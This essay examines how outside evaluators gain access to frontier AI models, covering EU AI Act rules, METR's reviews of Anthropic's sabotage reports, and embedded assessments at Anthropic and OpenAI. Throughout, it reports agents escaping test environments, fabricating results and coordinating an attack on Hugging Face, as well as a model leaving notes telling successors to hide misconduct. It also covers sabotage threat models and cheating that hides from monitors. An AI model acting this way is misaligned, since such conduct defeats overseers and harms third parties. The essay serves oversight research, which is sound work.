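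The second case is when the company can't find qualified evaluators. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company can proceed without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't specify what pay or contract terms the company has to offer, so a company might qualify for this exception because its own offer was too unattractive.

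Evaluations under the Code must also be reproducible. A signatory can show this by having an independent third party successfully repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving its data, code and methods to the AI Office. The second option doesn't require the signatory to let other researchers repeat the work.

### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code creates a separate route for monitoring models after release. Signatories have to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to:

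- the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk in question;
- its chain of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations.

The API credits that OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers could supply the first item, but not a helpful-only model. Unlike Appendix 3.4, Measure 3.5 doesn't mention activations, gradients or logits, so researchers running a probing study would have no clear claim to them under the measure. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too.

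This part of the Code is the most promising for academics because signatories have to publish their criteria for assessing applications. It also contains something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A signatory can't retaliate legally or technically against an evaluator for testing the model or publishing the findings, as long as she follows certain rules. For example, she can't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public. She also has to follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

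### How much depends on "adequate" and "appropriate"

The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which by itself would make activations, gradients and logits part of any adequate access. But the Code also says "as appropriate", so a developer can argue that a particular test doesn't need them. The Code's wording is still stronger than that of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which introduces the same items with "e.g."

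An evaluator's best argument for access to activations is the Code's separate requirement that signatories use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), Tlaie and Farrell argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks and check that it meets regulatory standards. A developer could reply that fine-tuning was more effective than probes in AISI's sandbagging game, but that would be a reason to let evaluators fine-tune the model. The Code mentions fine-tuning as a test method but leaves it out of its access list.

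Developers can also cite security as a reason to limit access. Under the Code, they should weigh the security risks of deeper access and limit how many people can reach unreleased weights through less protected interfaces. This is a good reason to isolate and monitor a white-box evaluation, but a weaker reason to refuse one, since signatories should also put suitable security measures in place for evaluations.

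Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels AL1 to AL3 as three standards of "appropriate" access under the Code. The Code's wording supports a graded reading because it ties information and time to the type of risk and the method of evaluation. A test of pathogen knowledge might need no more than a helpful-only version of the model at AL1, while a search for hidden objectives might need the activations at AL3. But a developer could offer AL1 for nearly everything and call it appropriate. The AI Office doesn't have to adopt this scale, and until it or a court settles what "appropriate" means, the developer makes the first judgement.

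### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission also depended on developers' goodwill before its enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI gave it access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to provide Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office could enforce the Act.

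Those powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission had said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it would still start with technical discussions and use compulsion where those fell short. The first formal requests for information went out later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The earlier date is more likely, because a Commission spokesman had already confirmed requests to more than 30 companies by 26 August, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

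Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the other about copyright and training data. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the Office supervises, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, but Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models.

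In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Office had decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also described using outside testers for very capable models as a duty under the Act. But the detailed rules on outside testers are in the voluntary Code, and a provider that hadn't signed it could argue that it complies with the Act in another way.

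Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to models that are still in testing. A Commission official responded that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. He gave the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a court read the Act more narrowly, the Commission might be unable to demand access to models before their release, when access is most useful.

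As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any model evaluation under Article 92. It could have begun one privately, since the article doesn't require an announcement. Staffing may limit how many evaluations it can do. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in spring 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's lead drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit alone.

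### Why academics still have no right of access

None of these rules entitles an ordinary academic to study a closed model. Article 92 gives access to the Commission and its appointed experts, for the Commission's purposes. The Code requires signatories to use external evaluators but lets them choose which ones. An academic with the right qualifications can apply under Measure 3.5, but the Code gives her no way to appeal if the company chooses other applicants.

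Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act works differently. A researcher who wants data from a very large online platform or search engine applies to a national regulator, not to the company. The regulator checks that she:

- belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests;
- discloses who funds the research;
- can protect the data, and needs it to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them;
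- will publish the results free of charge.

If a researcher meets the conditions, the regulator sends the platform a request that it has to fulfil. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to grant those changes, so the platform can't turn a researcher away because it dislikes her question.

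Article 40 of the Digital Services Act doesn't cover model internals. To give academics a comparable route to them, legislators would have to let a regulator approve researchers and order developers to give them access. Legislators would also have to decide how researchers could work on the weights without being able to copy them.

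## METR's work inside Anthropic and other developers

The non-profit METR has no legal right to examine closed models either. It negotiates with developers, who agreed to give it increasing access between 2023 and 2026. The earliest terms were so restrictive that METR refused to call the work an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect a release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

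### Reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage

By October 2025 METR could see material that Anthropic kept from the public. Anthropic had written a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model could poison the training data of its successors or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

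METR's job was to judge this argument, not to build a case of its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the unredacted material that Anthropic shared:

- the full risk report;
- a draft review of it by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team;
- sample data from the alignment tests behind the Claude 4 system card;
- the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy in its safety policy.

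METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It then asked follow-up questions, which Anthropic answered in writing and in calls with staff. METR asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it knew about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of the model, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and how far training might have put pressure on the model's chain of thought.

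An evaluator can't answer that last question by reading the chain of thought, because the model may have learned in training to leave bad reasons out. The people who trained it are better placed to know, but an outsider can't easily verify what they say. METR could publish only its checklist, not Anthropic's responses. Another evaluator could therefore put the same questions to another company, but couldn't check how METR had interpreted the responses it received.

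All of this was outside-the-box access. The non-public evidence for the review consisted of documents, data and answers, though METR also drew on results from its earlier work running Claude models.

Anthropic also gave METR the redacted version of the report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the model generations differ, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR judged the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marks each one where it occurs.

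One of the more important redacted figures was an estimate of the increase in effective compute between an earlier model and Opus 4. Effective compute is an estimate of how much computation a model's performance would have required with a fixed set of algorithms. If a developer doubles the computation it uses and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. The increase between two models helps an evaluator judge whether the newer one could be dramatically more capable. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise how it had ruled this out for Opus 4, and the final report discloses that METR received an estimate of the increase. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the estimate itself secret, so readers know that METR saw it and was satisfied with it, but they can't judge it themselves.

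METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR argued that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making this obvious, but considered this unlikely given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. An evaluator with access to activations could have used a probe to look for such reasoning, although AISI's sandbagging game suggests that the result might have been hard to interpret.

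An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the issues by revising its report before the review was published. The revisions probably improved the report, but METR's count is the public's only evidence of how much the draft needed fixing.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence for it

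METR (2026) published its next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. It again received the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria. In May it was much more critical of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including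 METR's own tests.

METR published both the original version of this review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended the original to readers. This let the public read objections that might have disappeared between drafts in 2025.

METR's check on secrecy did not cover everything Anthropic withheld, however. The section on risks from automated R&D relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the section, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator who judges only the redactions will miss results that a company left out of the report entirely.

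### Four companies in one report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally to find out whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. An agent could do this before its developer released the model, so METR examined each company's internal use of AI instead of waiting for a launch.

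METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes two kinds of access. Each company gave METR black-box access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also gave METR outside-the-box access, meaning non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was progressing.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report, published on 19 May. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. The report includes 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In these, agents deliberately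 acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or fabricating results.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas METR had previously had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But they kept considerable control over their own information, and METR is unusually frank about the consequences:

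- A company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- A company could redact or anonymise its information, and METR told readers only if it considered the change highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

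Companies could leave the pilot quietly, which makes it harder to generalise from the report. If companies with bad results were more likely to leave, those that stayed would look better than the industry as a whole. Readers can't tell whether any left. METR stands by its conclusions but says it didn't design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

METR employees have also worked inside developers on narrower tasks, such as stress-testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents.

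### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In November OpenAI signed agreements for a pilot with METR and three other organisations.

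Both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion to prevent this were having a developer's employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

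Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether major redactions were made.

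A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, a competitor could learn from the increase in effective compute for Opus 4, but METR needed that information to judge how much more capable the model might be. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a clause, a company could suppress a worrying result on the grounds that the evidence for it is confidential.

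Evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They couldn't rely on the government to impose these terms. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed late that month, listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but didn't specify how evaluators should carry it out.

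### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters, the six team members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

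This is a large change from the 2025 review, when METR mostly had to know what to ask for. Someone with access to internal systems can find problems that nobody thought to mention and check a polished risk report against the records behind it.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Without customer data, METR can't directly measure how often Claude misbehaves with real users. OpenAI relied on customer logs to compare tests with real use of Codex. METR could try the same comparison with Anthropic's internal use of Claude, but Anthropic's engineers may give the model quite different work than customers do.

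METR will publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promises that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

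It isn't entirely clear what Anthropic can redact. UA.News gives customer data, legally privileged information and architecture as examples of what can be redacted, but these are the same three categories that METR isn't supposed to see. The redaction rule may be there in case METR receives some of this material by accident. But Anthropic also describes information about computing power and training as too commercially sensitive to publish, and this is what it redacted in 2025. If the new rule covers this information too, METR could again have to base a conclusion on a figure that readers can't see.

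### Whether METR can read activations

"Employee-like access" doesn't establish whether METR can record Claude's activations, compute gradients or use the weights, and neither Reuters nor UA.News reports whether it can. The comparison with Anthropic's risk assessment teams doesn't show this either, since a team can write a risk report using other people's measurements. A company that guards its weights probably doesn't let most of its employees copy them.

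The restriction on architecture could also hinder white-box work. Recording activations at every layer, or gradients with respect to them, reveals how many layers the model has and how many numbers each one produces, which are basic facts about its architecture. Anthropic could avoid this by building a tool that trains a probe on METR's prompts and returns only the scores. METR could then test for evaluation awareness without learning the size of the network, but it would have to trust the tool or find a way to audit it.

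The arrangement is good evidence of wide outside-the-box access, but not of white-box access until Anthropic or METR says the team has worked with activations. METR might still do a lot with outside-the-box access. The review of the February risk report found serious problems by checking a survey, which required no access to the model's internals.

### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator

METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-like access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, with different rights to publish:

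| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named by Reuters |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the current review is finished.

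In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before METR. Anthropic hadn't yet settled what Faculty would see or how it would report its findings. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty presumably belongs in one of the lower tiers. If it is in the first tier, it needs permission to publish, even though Anthropic calls it an embedded evaluator.

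Anthropic says it requires its approval for new evaluators' reports because they are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship. A newcomer could misread a result, but Anthropic could correct the mistake by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply, without having the power to block the report. Evaluators in the first tier have an extra reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides whether to promote them.

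### METR's own requests and the AEF-1 standard

METR had set out what it thought investigators needed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least to review them in depth. According to The Decoder, they would need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
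- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the incident happened;
- interview staff;
- run classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

The classifiers would be language models with written instructions for sorting the data. If one found that a model had often cheated in training and received a high score for it, investigators would have a possible cause of the misbehaviour. Testing it would require what METR calls an ablation, in which the developer trains a version of the model without the suspect data and the investigators see whether the misbehaviour becomes rarer. This could be very expensive with a frontier model, and METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

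Like Anthropic's arrangement, this list emphasises records and people, although Anthropic's team is there to assess risk in general, not only after incidents. Apollo Research's proposal includes access to intermediate activations, whereas The Decoder's account of METR's requests mentions neither activations nor gradients. An ablation can show that certain data caused a behaviour without anyone looking inside the network, but it doesn't reveal what the model represents while it misbehaves.

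On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet the last of these fairly well, since METR can describe its access and dispute redactions. Private interviews may be more contentious. An engineer may hesitate to describe a problem that her manager would prefer to keep quiet if the developer's employees are watching the evaluators work, which is one of the measures Reuters reported.

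The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a more general standard called AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to it. SecureBio also helped to develop it. SecureBio says that, in applying the standard, it requests versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which configurations it received, and tells readers if its access was insufficient. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot have results redacted for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

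METR's terms at Anthropic are broadly compatible with this. SecureBio's are harder to reconcile with it, because a first-tier report appears only if Anthropic approves it. A rule against redacting bad results offers little protection if the company can withhold the whole document. SecureBio might answer that its principles apply to assessments of models, and that here it is reviewing a chapter of a company's report. Even so, readers would struggle to tell a review that found nothing alarming from one that Anthropic had declined to approve.

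### Objections to the arrangement

Developers choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that developers could control the access evaluators depend on, and so have leverage over what evaluators report. Anthropic's answer is partly to look for evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and their tests, and who are independent, which rules out holding equity in the company. Anthropic also gave METR its widest access five months after METR had publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wants only flattering evaluators, but it is just one case, and METR had accepted the report's conclusion. When the European Commission appoints its own experts, the developer doesn't choose them.

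METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It does accept free access and tokens from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some of the work it does for them, discloses the funding, and refuses any that depends on the results.

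But even a well-funded evaluator can depend on a developer for access. METR said in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the pilot and some of its judgements about redactions. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later examined the Hugging Face incident, they weighed the risk that a harsh report would deter developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their findings. The protection from retaliation that evaluators requested in their public letter would help, particularly if it stopped companies from ending evaluators' access over what they had published.

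Faculty raises a different concern. Accenture advises companies on how to use AI, so it could have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a major developer, even if Faculty earns little from evaluations. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are useful only if people trust them. The principle is sound, but readers would learn more from a list of Accenture's dealings with Anthropic and the terms on which Faculty can publish.

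Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticized the size of the METR team, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind the process. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

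A rough calculation supports him. Six people who each read 100 transcripts a day would read 12,000 in 20 working days. If one transcript in 100,000 contains serious misbehaviour, a random sample of that size has only about an 11 per cent chance of including a case. It would be better to have a language model search all the transcripts and pass on the suspicious ones, but the reviewers' results would then depend on how well it searched.

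Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, and thought Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, was more enthusiastic and hoped the arrangement would become standard among developers. METR can probably afford to hire more people, but Anthropic would have to give them access and be satisfied that they could keep its secrets. METR tries to ensure this with six levels of confidentiality that limit who sees what, described in its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

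More staff wouldn't make METR's work easier for others to check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face is also discussing an evaluator role with Anthropic, and its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR can publish its test methods and checklists for others to use. But if a conclusion rests on an internal document or a conversation with an engineer, a second team would need similar access to Anthropic to repeat the work.

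## OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce

OpenAI brought outside researchers onto its premises in the summer of 2026, months before it signed any agreement on embedded evaluators. In July, about 700 of its agents, which should have been working in isolation on a cyber test, used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's team was Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

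### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the visit was originally two days long, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI then invited the team back twice in August, for two days each time, which improved the evidence a lot. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample like that can show how the attack worked, but not how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for any contact with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

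The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators' main evidence was text rather than activations. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could run GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers. But Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Nearly all the others were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so the investigators couldn't test how it would behave in a similar situation.

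The team had far too much transcript text to read themselves. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours for a single transcript of 2 million tokens, and many were longer. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

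Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model instead would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might not have wanted a rival's product to process its raw transcripts. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily. The team couldn't pursue this because it was out of scope.

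OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in public, so they paraphrased some of the others. They were allowed to describe the terms of their work, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, about 400 times the usual grant from OpenAI's or Anthropic's credit programme.

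### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments. Its post, which thezvi quotes at length, promises assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each of the four organisations gets a different selection:

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
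|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and could anyone detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests after training? | What do a model's internals reveal about risks and unwanted behaviour during training? |
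| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints | Checkpoints from that run | Selected public and unreleased models | Internal models during training |
| Data and records | Relevant code and training data, training runs with available reasoning and rewards, flagged behaviour | Transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | The tests and their results, data on model behaviour, safety documents | Internal signals from training |
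| Staff contact | Employees OpenAI has approved | No terms reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Duration | Four months | No length reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No length reported |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, after redaction | Findings, except on internal-only models | Some findings as the work progresses |
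| Payment | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The payment details come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), which also reports that METR and Transluce may accept computing or API credits. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to favour attempts that score well.

Apollo Research has six people on the project. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI words these as claims in its own favour, for instance that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single transcript could refute that claim, but supporting it is much harder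 because Apollo would need to know that the records it didn't see contained no attempts.

Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. The same rule covers redactions from Apollo's reports. If OpenAI removes the evidence behind a conclusion, Apollo may explain how the removal affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it. The Hugging Face investigators had weaker protection, since OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

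Within the chosen training run, METR can decide what to search for, try to provoke misbehaviour in the checkpoints, and change its approach as it learns more. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still had no agreed scope.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will judge OpenAI's tests. In 2027 it hopes to examine how the test results affect decisions to release a model. But Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI uses such models itself and the Hugging Face attack came mostly from one.

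### Why assessors want the training run

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. This kind of access can show what a model does, but it gives little evidence of how the behavior arose.

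Suppose a model cheats on 8 per cent of its tasks halfway through training. The developer starts penalising it whenever a monitor catches it cheating, and by the end the monitor catches it on 0.5 per cent. An outside researcher who tests only the finished model with a similar monitor will also get about 0.5 per cent, and she can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or has learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. With checkpoints and transcripts from before and after the change, she can use a different method to look for cheating in both. If that method finds cheating on 8 per cent of tasks before and 6 per cent after, the penalty has mostly hidden the cheating.

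Training records can also show whether a good test result is meaningful. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. He argues in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that only training data and evaluation logs can establish whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

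Some misbehaviour is easiest to find in training records. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users. A tester might notice the finished model hiding an error but wouldn't see those instructions. Other patterns appear only when researchers compare checkpoints. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models could increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

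After the Hugging Face attack, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training and deployment had produced them, The Decoder reported. METR's new assessment can address part of that question. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post that the scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. If the behaviour behind the next incident develops in another training run, METR may not see it.

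A training run is also hard to inspect, because it can produce far more transcripts than the 1,300 that overwhelmed three investigators in August. Assessors will again depend on AI agents to read them, but will have weeks or months to check the agents' work. They can also plant known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts to measure how many the agents miss.

### Goodfire's analysis of model internals

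The company Goodfire develops interpretability tools. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) described the company's platform, Ember, as a way to decode a model's neurons and use them to change how the model behaves. Neurons are the individual units in a network, and their outputs form part of its activations.

Goodfire's researchers will use their platform at OpenAI to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. The work will focus on "model forensics", according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (IT之家). Goodfire will analyse the model's internal computations during training to look for known risks and for anomalies that ordinary monitoring may miss.

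A researcher might run the same prompts through a series of checkpoints and save the activations from each. She could use these to measure how strongly the model represents an idea such as "a grader will check my answer". If the reading doubled between two checkpoints, she would look for training episodes in between that rewarded the model for pleasing the grader. OpenAI could then repeat that stretch of training without those episodes. If the reading then stayed low, the episodes were probably the cause.

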